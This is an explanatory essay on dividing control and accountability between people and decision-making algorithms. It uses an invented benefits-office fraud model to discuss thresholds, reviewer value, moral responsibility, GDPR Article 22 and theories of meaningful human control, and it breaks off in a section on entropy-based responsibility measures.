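# Dividing Control and Accountability Between People and Decision-Making Algorithms

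## How a decision is divided between people and an algorithm

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer program to make a decision or to help a person make it. Banks use such programs to judge loan applications, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and employment offices use them to choose who gets a place on a training course. Sometimes the program's output takes effect automatically, but Busuioc (2020) observed in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that in government a person more often has the last word. That person makes only part of the decision, because other people have already chosen what the program is for, which records it uses and how suspicious a case must look before anyone examines it. Working out how much control each of them has, and who should answer for any harm, is a matter of philosophy and law as much as engineering.

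In an invented example, a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month, 300 of which should not be paid. A model flags 500 claims as suspicious, of which 200 should not be paid and 300 are valid. A reviewer (the person who confirms, changes or rejects an algorithm's output before it takes effect) looks at each flag. If she confirms it, the payment stops; if she dismisses it, the money goes out. The model finds two thirds of the claims that should not be paid and misses the other 100. Three in five flags fall on people who are owed their money, even though the model flags only about 3% of valid claims, because valid claims outnumber the rest by 32 to 1.

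### Model, score and threshold

An algorithm is a set of rules that a computer carries out in order. In older software, programmers wrote the rules themselves, such as "stop the payment if declared income exceeds the limit." For a learned model, they write a procedure that extracts rules from past cases. The office gives this procedure several thousand old claims. Each claim has features, such as the number of recent changes of address, and a label recording whether it turned out to be wrongly paid. During training, the procedure predicts the labels from the features, measures the error, and adjusts the weight on each feature to reduce it. Busuioc describes the result as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which the office can apply to claims outside the training data.

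A very small model might have two features and produce a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 0.8 × (changes of address this year) + 3.4 × (1 if declared income differs from the tax record, otherwise 0)

For example, a seasonal farm worker has moved twice this year. Her claim is correct, but her declared income differs from the tax record because the record is three months out of date. Her z is −4 + 1.6 + 3.4 = 1, which gives a score of 73. If she had moved only once, the score would be 55. Anyone can read this formula and see what counted against her, which nobody can do with a model that has millions of weights.

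In this office, only 40% of the claims that score above 70 are wrongly paid, so a score of 73 does not mean that her claim has a 73% chance of being wrong. The scores overstate the risk because the old claims came from inspectors' files, and inspectors mostly opened files that already looked suspicious.

People choose the threshold, which is the score above which the office flags a case. Suppose the office tries three thresholds on the same month's claims. The reviewer confirms every flag on a wrongly paid claim and dismisses four out of five flags on correctly paid ones.

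| Threshold | Flags | Wrongly paid claims stopped | Wrongly paid claims missed | Correct claims flagged | Correct claims stopped after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 220 | 130 | 170 | 90 | 18 |
| 70 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 60 |
| 60 | 1,100 | 240 | 60 | 860 | 172 |

When the threshold drops from 70 to 60, nobody decides any single case differently. The model gives every claim the same score as before, and the reviewer judges every file by the same standard. Yet 112 more people lose money that the office owes them. (The reviewer would also have to stay equally accurate with more than twice as many files, which is a generous assumption.)

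The same figures show that choosing a threshold involves a value judgement. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 stops 70 more wrongly paid claims and 42 more correct ones, or 0.6 correct claims for each wrong one. Lowering it from 70 to 60 stops 40 more wrongly paid claims and 112 more correct ones, or 2.8 correct claims for each wrong one. The second change makes sense only if letting one wrong payment through is at least 2.8 times as bad as stopping a correct one. Whoever sets the threshold at 60 has in effect made that judgement, perhaps without seeing the figure.

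Designers of medical tests openly trade one kind of error for another. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers had made missed cancers highly improbable and taken much less precaution against false alarms. Most people would accept that priority for cancer, but it is much less obviously right for benefits, where a false alarm may stop a payment that somebody needs for rent.

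### From purpose to appeal

The office had settled much about the farm worker's claim before she filled in the form. Ministers and senior managers set the purpose, in this case to stop wrongful payments. They could have used many of the same records to find people who had not received money the office owed them. Mistakes at this stage are usually omissions. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) gives the example of delivery rounds. Someone who plans a round by hand tries to keep it short but cannot find the shortest one, which leaves the driver some slack to adapt. An algorithm finds a much shorter round and removes that slack. The better a program is at reaching its stated goal, the more harm it does when that goal leaves something out.

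Next, analysts must decide what the model will predict. No record shows directly which payments were wrong, so they choose something the office did record, perhaps that an inspector later reduced the payment. This outcome doesn't distinguish fraud from honest mistakes on a long form or the office's own arithmetic errors, so a model that predicts it well will also flag people who find forms difficult. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) trace some harms to how an aim is translated into a task. They also describe a more basic modelling error, which is assuming that the cases fall into separable categories at all.

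The training data can also distort the model, because labels exist only for claims that somebody inspected. If inspectors used to concentrate on people who move often, the files will contain many wrong payments among those people and few among everyone else, regardless of the true rates, and training will put a weight on changes of address. The distortion can also reinforce itself. Busuioc describes how this happens in policing. A program wrongly marks a district as high in crime, so more officers patrol it and make more arrests. Those arrests become new training data that seem to confirm the prediction. The benefits office runs the same risk each time it retrains the model on claims the model selected.

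During training, developers build many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on some measure. Cooper and colleagues mention overall accuracy as a typical choice, but it would be a poor one here. The office's model makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 claims (300 mistaken flags and 100 misses), so its accuracy is 96%. A program that never flagged anything would make only 300 mistakes, all of them misses, and its accuracy would be 97%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose that program, even though it is useless.

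Next, managers may set the threshold themselves after weighing missed payments against stopped ones, or they may keep the supplier's default, which leaves that judgment to the supplier.

In daily use, problems usually arise because conditions have changed since the training data was collected. For example, parliament may change an income rule, or a tax record may lag three months behind a seasonal wage. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that a fixed procedure produces unwanted effects whenever circumstances change and the inputs do not reflect the change. The farm worker is flagged for this reason, since the formula works as designed but uses a number that is no longer accurate.

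Her file then reaches the reviewer, who may have information the model lacks, such as a letter from the employer, but may also have prejudices the model does not have. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, analysed this stage for public employment services, where a program predicts, for example, a job-seeker's chance of finding work within three months and recommends whether to fund a course. Leaders choose the algorithm to serve their own goals, while caseworkers make the final decision. If caseworkers may override the algorithm freely, leaders have no control over which goals the service pursues. A cap on overrides does not fully solve this. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that, even with a cap, leaders can pick the wrong algorithm if they ignore what caseworkers will do. One remedy they suggest is to choose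 the algorithm that would do best if caseworkers behaved as unhelpfully as they could. Their result is evidence against the common belief that having a person make the final decision can only make the process safer.

The last stage is the appeal, if there is one. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, counts the lack of any route to appeal and redress as a glaring source of injustice. Without appeals, the office also loses information about its mistakes. At a threshold of 70, it stops 60 correct claims a month. If a third of those claimants appeal and win, the office learns of 20 mistakes. The other 40 claims stay on file as wrong payments that were rightly stopped, and the next round of training will use those incorrect records.

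| Stage | Who can change it | Who sees its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ministers, senior managers | Claimants; managers see monthly totals |
| What to predict | Analysts, with managers' approval | Reviewers, as the same kind of mistaken flag again and again |
| Data and labels | Analysts; inspectors, through the files they open | The groups that inspectors used to check most |
| Training | Developers | Developers, on test data only |
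| Threshold | Managers, or the supplier | Reviewers, as workload; claimants, as stopped payments |
| Use | Staff who run the model and maintain the records | Reviewers, if they compare the flag with the file |
| Review | The reviewer, and whoever sets her time and powers | Claimants |
| Appeal | The appeal body | Claimants who appeal; the office, if it counts the results |

The people who can change a stage are seldom the ones it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes the same point about designers, who decide in advance how a system should make decisions and rarely see how those decisions affect individuals, sometimes years later. The farm worker, by contrast, is affected by all eight stages but can act only at the last. There are also some problems that nobody takes responsibility for. Bellenguez and colleagues note that when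 analysts and decision-makers share responsibility, each side assumes that the other will handle certain cases. The stale tax record could easily be one of them, if the analysts assume that the office keeps its records current and the office assumes that the model allows for delay.

### Control, responsibility and accountability

Control is the ability to notice that a decision is going wrong, understand enough to judge it, and change it in time. The reviewer has control over the farm worker's case if she can spot the old tax record, see that the score depended on it, and dismiss the flag before the payment stops. A "dismiss" button lets her change the decision, but it doesn't help her notice or understand the error.

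Monitoring and foresight both contribute to control. Monitoring is observing a system's decisions and their results well enough to detect errors. A manager who counts successful appeals each month is doing some monitoring. An explanation is an account of why a system decided as it did, accurate enough to act on. A reviewer can go straight to the error after reading "income differs from a tax record dated March", but not after reading "high risk". Foresight is the ability to anticipate a type of failure before it does harm, such as realising in spring that the system will mistakenly flag seasonal workers in summer.

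Responsibility has several meanings, and arguments about algorithms often switch between them. Causal responsibility is how much a person or system, including a model, made a difference to an outcome, regardless of blame. Moral responsibility means that praise or blame would be fitting, and on the usual view it applies only to people and perhaps to organisations. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what a court can enforce, such as compensation or a fine. Liability does not always require fault. Under strict liability, a dairy must pay for illness caused by its spoiled milk even if it took normal care.

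The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Busuioc and many others build on this definition. Busuioc divides the process into information, explanation and the possibility of consequences. An office that publishes its error rates but answers to no one who can question or sanction it has provided only the information.

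Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable without being morally responsible. On one prominent view, as Lechterman reports, people owe an account of something only if they are morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum held that people may have to answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did, even when they are not to blame. Her position suits public bodies better, because a director can owe parliament an account of a threshold that a supplier set years earlier, whether or not anyone would blame the director for it.

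Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most regard each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. "Control" here means roughly that the person acted freely. The working definition above also includes some understanding, which philosophers place under knowledge.

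The knowledge condition plausibly requires a person to be aware of what she is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he ignored a clear warning sign above the button, because most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is at fault for it. A reviewer who confirms the farm worker's flag, believing that somebody has checked the tax record, is in John's position. Whether she has an excuse depends on what the office told her and what she could have looked up.

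Whether someone can be blamed for a threshold depends heavily on how specific her awareness of the harm must be. Some philosophers require a person to have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Others require only that she believed somebody might come to harm, and many ask only whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A manager who lowers the threshold to 60 cannot name any of the 112 additional people who will lose money, but she can know from a table like the one above that there will be about 112 of them. On all but a very strict reading of the awareness requirement, she knows enough to be blamed if the choice was wrong. The reviewer can less easily foresee the total than the manager can, but is better placed to prevent each individual harm.

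The central argument about such arrangements is that the people in charge lose control over decisions when there are too many to watch and they are too complex to explain. People need monitoring to notice that a decision has gone wrong and correct it, and they need some explanation of why the model raised a flag to tell whether it was mistaken. They also learn which failures to expect largely from failures they have seen and understood, so they lose foresight as well. On this view, without control and foresight there are no longer grounds for holding them morally responsible. The step most open to doubt is the assumption that people must follow individual decisions. A manager who checks a random sample of stopped claims can discover that too many were correct, and raise the threshold, without being able to explain any of the scores.

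### Where the question came from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that automatic programming leaves designers and operators without an understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. People may then fail to foresee unwanted consequences in time to step in.

In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed the tasks that people did better and those that machines did better, so that designers could assign each task to whichever was better at it. Later research found that automation mostly changes people's work instead of removing it. The former operator becomes a supervisor. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* therefore treats the amount of automation as a social and ethical choice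 as well as a technical one.

In the 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which Cooper and colleagues revisit, Nissenbaum warned that computers were causing more and more harms for which nobody took responsibility, and described four barriers to accountability.

The best-known barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands". No single person decides everything about a piece of software, because teams build it from modules written by other teams, and it runs alongside other programs on another firm's hardware. The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic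 error messages that she ignored them. The investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Nissenbaum held that someone could still be to blame even when it was hard to find out who.

The remaining barriers are partly matters of habit. Programmers speak of "bugs" as a natural hazard, so errors that better practice would have prevented seem like bad luck. People blame the computer, although it cannot intend harm. Software firms claim ownership rights but disclaim liability in their licence terms. Nissenbaum attributes these barriers to how firms produce and sell software and how institutions adopt it, not to the nature of software, so people could change them.

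Learned models raise some of the barriers. Matthias argued that the makers of machines that keep learning in use cannot predict what the machines will do. This leaves a "responsibility gap", in which no person seems to meet the ordinary conditions of responsibility for a harm. Cooper and colleagues instead point out that developers now often start from a model that many people at another company built, but they regard tracing harm through such layers as a technical problem that people can solve. They also find that it has become more plausible to excuse errors as inevitable bugs, because a statistical model is bound to get some cases wrong. If tests put a skin-cancer detector's accuracy at 94% and it performs at that level in the clinic, its developers can say that they expected all of its mistakes. The benefits office could say the same of its 300 mistaken flags a month, although their number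 depends on a threshold that somebody chose and could raise.

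## Choosing which decisions the algorithm may make alone

The threshold determines how many claims the model flags, but the office must also decide what a flag does. The model can advise, in which case the payment continues until a reviewer stops it. It can decide subject to a reviewer's veto, in which case the payment ends 48 hours after the flag unless the reviewer dismisses the flag first. Or it can decide alone, in which case the payment ends at once.

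On most days, the results are the same whether the model only advises or the 48-hour rule applies, because the same reviewer reads the same files. They differ when she is ill or the queue is too long. Claimants whose files she has not reached then lose their money under the 48-hour rule, but would keep it if the model only advised.

The office's reviewer already looks only at flagged claims, and the rest go through unexamined. In effect, the model decides alone when the result favours the claimant and advises when it does not. This split is defensible if the office can get back a wrong payment more easily than a claimant can recover from missing a rent payment.

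### Stages and levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages and argues that designers should decide separately how much to automate each one.

| Stage | In the benefits office | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetching the claim and the tax record | Computer |
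| Analysing information | Calculating the score | Computer |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing whether to stop the payment | Model proposes, reviewer confirms |
| Carrying it out | Stopping the payment and sending a letter | Computer, once the reviewer confirms |

They also used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The office's current arrangement is at level 5 for the decision itself, and the 48-hour rule would move it to level 6.

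Separating the stages helps locate problems. The farm worker's outdated tax record enters at the first stage. The reviewer works at the third, so she can catch the error only if her screen shows the record's date.

A system's level of automation describes the formal arrangement, which may differ from what happens at work. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who used decision-making systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors treated the system's output as a suggestion and made the final call. The bankers had to explain loan refusals that an automated system had issued. In management, some outputs were called recommendations, but everyone expected staff to follow them. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each pattern is. Lee and colleagues also point out that the person using a system often did not choose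 its level of automation, even when she must answer for the result.

### What people and machines do better

The oldest way to assign each stage is to ask whether people or machines are better at it. In 1951, Fitts's group judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. It judged machines better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, computing and doing many things at once. Some of this is now out of date. Few people would now expect a person to recall facts better than a database, and learned models are used mainly to recognise patterns.

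Engineers call lists of what people and machines each do better MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) accepts that they are partly true. People can bend a rule for an unusual case and answer questions about their reasons, but they are also inconsistent, slow and expensive. Algorithms are fast, consistent and cheap to copy, but they tend to do worse on cases unlike their training data, and they handle unwritten norms badly.

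The "MABA-MABA trap" is their name for a mistake lawmakers make with such lists. Lawmakers see that an algorithm lacks the flexibility people have, so they add a person to the process. They assume the combination will have the strengths of both, but it may just as easily have the weaknesses of both. A reviewer can slow the algorithm down without correcting it, or override it in prejudiced ways.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate the problem with the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode to give his crew more control. He did not know that this gave them less control, because it removed several safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that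 neither helmsman saw that the wrong station was steering.

They advise regulators to say what the person is there to do. Correcting errors is only one of the nine roles they list. A person may also be there to give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take the blame, slow the process down or preserve a job. The role affects how to judge whether a reviewer is worth having. If she is there to correct errors, the office can judge her by counting them. If claimants are entitled to have a person hear them, she may be worth having even if the number of errors stays the same.

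### Judging a particular decision

The office needs to know how accurate the model, the reviewer and the two together are on its own claims, because general comparisons between people and machines do not settle what to do with a particular decision. It also needs to know how accuracy varies between groups of claimants, since a model that is more accurate than caseworkers overall may do much worse on seasonal workers.

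How easily somebody can reverse a mistake also matters. Wrongly stopping a payment is a nuisance if the office can restore it the next morning, with arrears, but if correction takes three months, the farm worker may have lost her home by then. The office can partly control this, for example by continuing to pay while it investigates and recovering the money later if the flag was right.

Sometimes there is no time for a person to act. A trading program can make many more trades while somebody is still diagnosing a fault, so a right to veto trades would be of little use. People then have to control the program beforehand by limiting what it may do. A benefits office can't use lack of time to justify leaving people out of a decision to stop a payment, because a day's delay costs it very little.

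Perhaps the best reason to keep a person involved is that she can add information, such as the employer's letter or what she learns from a phone call to check it. If she sees only the score and the two features behind it, she is predicting the same thing as the model from the same information, and there is little reason to expect her to do it better.

### What a reviewer is worth

The office can put several of these considerations into one calculation. The reviewer described earlier dismissed four out of five mistaken flags and never dismissed a correct one, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that she dismisses 60% of the 300 mistaken flags and 10% of the 200 correct ones. Compared with letting the model decide alone, she saves 180 valid claims from being stopped and lets 20 wrong payments through. She also has to read all 500 files. Reviewing therefore pays off if

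180 × cost of a false stop > 20 × cost of a miss + 500 × cost of a review

If a false stop costs 400 euros, a miss 600 and a review 15, the left side comes to 72,000 euros and the right side to 19,500, so the reviewer saves a net 52,500 euros a month.

A more passive reviewer might dismiss only 5% of the mistaken flags and 1% of the correct ones. She would prevent 15 false stops, which saves 6,000 euros, but the two correct flags she dismissed would cost 1,200 euros and her reading would cost 7,500. The office would therefore lose 2,700 euros by having her review the flags.

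| Arrangement | Valid claims stopped | Wrong claims paid | Monthly cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 300 | 180,000 |
| Model alone, threshold 70 | 300 | 100 | 180,000 |
| Model alone, threshold 80 | 90 | 170 | 138,000 |
| Threshold 70, careful reviewer | 120 | 120 | 127,500 |
| Threshold 70, passive reviewer | 285 | 102 | 182,700 |

At these costs, using the model alone at a threshold of 70 has no net benefit, because the harm from 300 false stops cancels the benefit of catching 200 wrong payments. Adding the passive reviewer makes the result slightly worse than having no model. Raising the threshold to 80 without a reviewer achieves most of the benefit of adding the careful reviewer.

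With these figures, the mistaken flags and the correct flags each represent 120,000 euros, so the reviewer's monthly value is

120,000 × (share of mistaken flags dismissed − share of correct flags dismissed) − 7,500

The reviewer saves the office more than she costs only if the difference between the two shares exceeds 6.25 percentage points. A reviewer who decided each file by coin toss would look very independent because she would dismiss half of all flags, but she would lose the office 7,500 euros a month.

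The answer also depends on whose costs the office counts. The 400 euros for a false stop include harm to the claimant, such as late rent and borrowing. An office that counted only its own expense of correcting the mistake might use 100 euros instead. The left side would fall to 18,000, below 19,500, and the same careful reviewer would seem a waste of money. The reviewer breaks even at about 108 euros per false stop.

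### Waiting until the algorithm is better than people

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI and to worsen it when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

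These experiments are too old to show what AI can do now. The pattern may still hold even if the averages change, however, because it depends on people's ability to tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. If it does, a reviewer will lower accuracy on more decisions as models improve. The result may not apply to the office's own reviewer, though, because few of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, and a participant who sees the same information as the AI has less to add than a caseworker who can phone someone for more information.

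Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have somewhat reluctantly come to support the rule that nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the decision, or at the part of it the tool takes over. They argue from the finding that people, experts and novices alike, watch a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and that training helps little. Users stay alert when a tool is poor, and a nearly perfect tool hardly needs watching. The dangerous tools are those in between, which are right often enough that people stop checking but wrong often enough to do serious harm.

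The rule still allows some use of tools that fall short. Designers can break up a decision, automate only the parts that a machine does extremely well, and leave the person with real work on the rest. At many borders, for example, electronic gates check passports while officers and sniffer dogs handle other parts of the job. The benefits office could let a computer check the date on every tax record, with no need for the reviewer to supervise, and have her judge whether the employer's letter explains the difference in income.

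The rule also permits a plainly imperfect tool as a second opinion, if the tool uses information that a person could not process. The rule's supporters give the example of software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. This exception becomes less safe as the tool improves, because the people using it may gradually stop thinking for themselves.

This rule works well in the benefits example for deciding whether to replace people. The model alone is no better than paying every claim, so the office should not let it stop payments by itself. The rule would be too strict for deciding whether to use a tool at all if it made no exception for second opinions, since the same model saves 52,500 euros a month when a careful reviewer checks it. Waiting for a better model also has a drawback. If nobody would otherwise examine most claims, a tool that is worse than a good inspector can still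 be an improvement.

The meaning of "better than people" is also unclear. Supporters of the rule cite a system that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts. But predicting what judges will decide is a different task from deciding a case well. The benefits model has the same limitation because it learned from inspectors' decisions.

The evidence for complacency comes largely from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, where operators may wait hours for a rare failure. The benefits reviewer, by contrast, sees three mistaken flags in every five. These constantly remind her that the model can be wrong, which should help keep her alert, by the reasoning behind the rule. If the office improved the model until only one flag in fifty was mistaken, it would have more reason to worry about her attention.

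### The legal limit on automatic decisions

In the EU, the law may bar an algorithm from deciding alone even if it is more accurate than people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

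Stopping a benefit has legal effects. The claimant has no contract with the office, and her consent would hardly be free if she needed the money. The office would therefore need a law authorising the model to stop payments by itself.

In *OQ v. Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU held in December 2023 that a credit score was itself an automated decision because a bank drew strongly on it. The agency calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent it to the bank. A bank employee made the final decision, but a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, many companies used to think that they could avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the last step.

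The court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency could then say it had only supplied information, while the bank generally could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

The passive reviewer in the benefits office confirms 483 of 500 flags. If an outside company supplied the scores, a court could plausibly treat them as the real decisions. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that a reviewer is passive, since she may have good reason to agree with an accurate model. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) compares cases in which regulators had to decide whether a person's involvement counted. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority considered exam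 software that scored students on the likelihood of cheating. Professors had the final say but no guidance on how to interpret the scores, and the authority thought they might confirm them routinely. The same year, the Spanish authority found that the bank Caixabank was not making solely automated decisions, because its employees used their own judgement when they set credit and prices. How to test for such judgement is a separate question, but a job title and a "confirm" button are clearly not enough to show it.

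In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied *SCHUFA* to KSV1870, a credit agency. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, a consumer applied online for a contract with an energy supplier and received a confirmation, then a rejection within about a minute. The authority found that no person had taken part in the rejection and that KSV1870's score had been decisive. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no consent, so the authority prohibited it from calculating scores about that consumer for automated decisions unless the consumer agreed. The supplier could rely on the exception for contracts, but the authority reprimanded it for failing to explain the process. When two organisations contribute to the same rejection, it may be that only one of them had the right to automate its part.

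The European Commission has proposed a new version of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this version moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appeared to drop the change from their first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), but a second compromise in April restored part of it. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender, for example, could rely on the exception even if it employed enough clerks to assess applications.

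None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament start only once its members have agreed theirs (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

The United Kingdom has already gone further. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts this among the most significant departures from the EU's version since Brexit. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a permissive system that relies on safeguards. Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains that the restriction now covers only significant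 decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, such as health records, and that even those are allowed under certain conditions. The restriction would therefore not prevent a British benefits office from letting the model stop the farm worker's payment on the basis of her income and changes of address, though the office would still have to meet the remaining safeguards. If the office added her medical history to the model, the restriction would apply.

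## Testing whether a human reviewer has real control

To test whether its reviewer has control, an office must find out what she can see, what she can change, and what happens to her when she disagrees with the model.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action would prevent it (causal power), she knows about the danger and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

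Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The benefits reviewer's "dismiss" button would be a pseudo-option if the office drew up its payment list on Wednesday and she dismissed the flag on Thursday, because the file would change but the farm worker would still go unpaid. How much power a person needs depends on the job. Dismissing one flag is enough to protect the farm worker but not the next seasonal worker with an outdated tax record, so the reviewer also needs somebody who must act on her reports.

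Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The reviewer needs to know the date of the tax record, but not every weight in the model.

A person has self-control if she can decide on any course open to her and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, so attention depends partly on workload.

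A reviewer with fitting intentions, meaning ones that suit the role, wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. In an extreme case, a racist overseeing university admissions overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts between a reviewer's duties are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must check a hiring system for unfairness but also invite only the candidates who look best. The benefits reviewer would face a similar conflict if the office ranked its staff by how much money they saved.

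Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so they define an effective reviewer as one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The racist overseer is responsible but not effective. A conscientious reviewer who cannot see the date of the tax record is neither responsible nor effective, at least for that kind of mistake.

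Sterz and colleagues deliberately used words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which leave open how much of each condition a reviewer needs, because a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of oversight. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding faults in oversight than for certifying that it is adequate. They also help explain why some safeguards backfire. For example, if an office requires a written report for every dismissed flag but not for a confirmed one, a reviewer who has doubts but cannot easily put them into words may confirm the flag to avoid the report.

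### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) assess control by looking at the whole arrangement instead of one person in it. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and helps cause the result, but has very little control.

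They propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The benefits office stops payments because some people are not entitled to them. If an outdated record leads the office to stop the farm worker's payment, the arrangement has not responded to the fact that she is entitled to it.

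The office can test for tracking by changing one fact at a time in a copy of her file. Updating the tax record lowers her score from 73 to 8, as it should. But removing one of her two changes of address also lowers the score below the threshold, even though moving house has no bearing on whether the office owes her money. Because the model responds to this irrelevant fact, the arrangement as a whole tracks the right facts only if the reviewer corrects for it.

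The tracing condition requires that any outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. A reviewer who assumes somebody else has checked the tax record does not meet this standard. A manager probably qualifies if they chose the threshold after studying its error rates and know that tax records lag behind seasonal wages. If the supplier chose the threshold and nobody at the office knows why, the arrangement may fail the condition even though every file has a reviewer's name on it.

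An office can meet one condition without the other. A well-informed director could accept responsibility for every stopped payment while the model kept using old tax records. The tracking condition is also weak when the people affected are outside the organisation, because it refers to the reasons of those who design and deploy the system. A claimant's need to pay rent therefore counts only if the office gives it weight. The word "moral" is presumably meant to exclude an office that is simply harsh, but whoever applies the test must then judge which reasons are moral.

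### Measuring influence

Unlike these two accounts, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a numerical measure of causal responsibility, based on how uncertain the result remains once we know what the machine did. The model attributes that remaining uncertainty to the person.

Pick a claim at random from the month's 10,000. Let Y be the model's flag, which is 1 if the model flagged the claim and 0 if it did not. Let Z be the final result, which is 1 if the payment stops and 0 if it goes out. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain a variable is. If a variable has two possible values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy in bits is

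H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. Here, it is the average of Z's entropy among flagged claims and its entropy among unflagged claims, weighted by the number of claims in each group.

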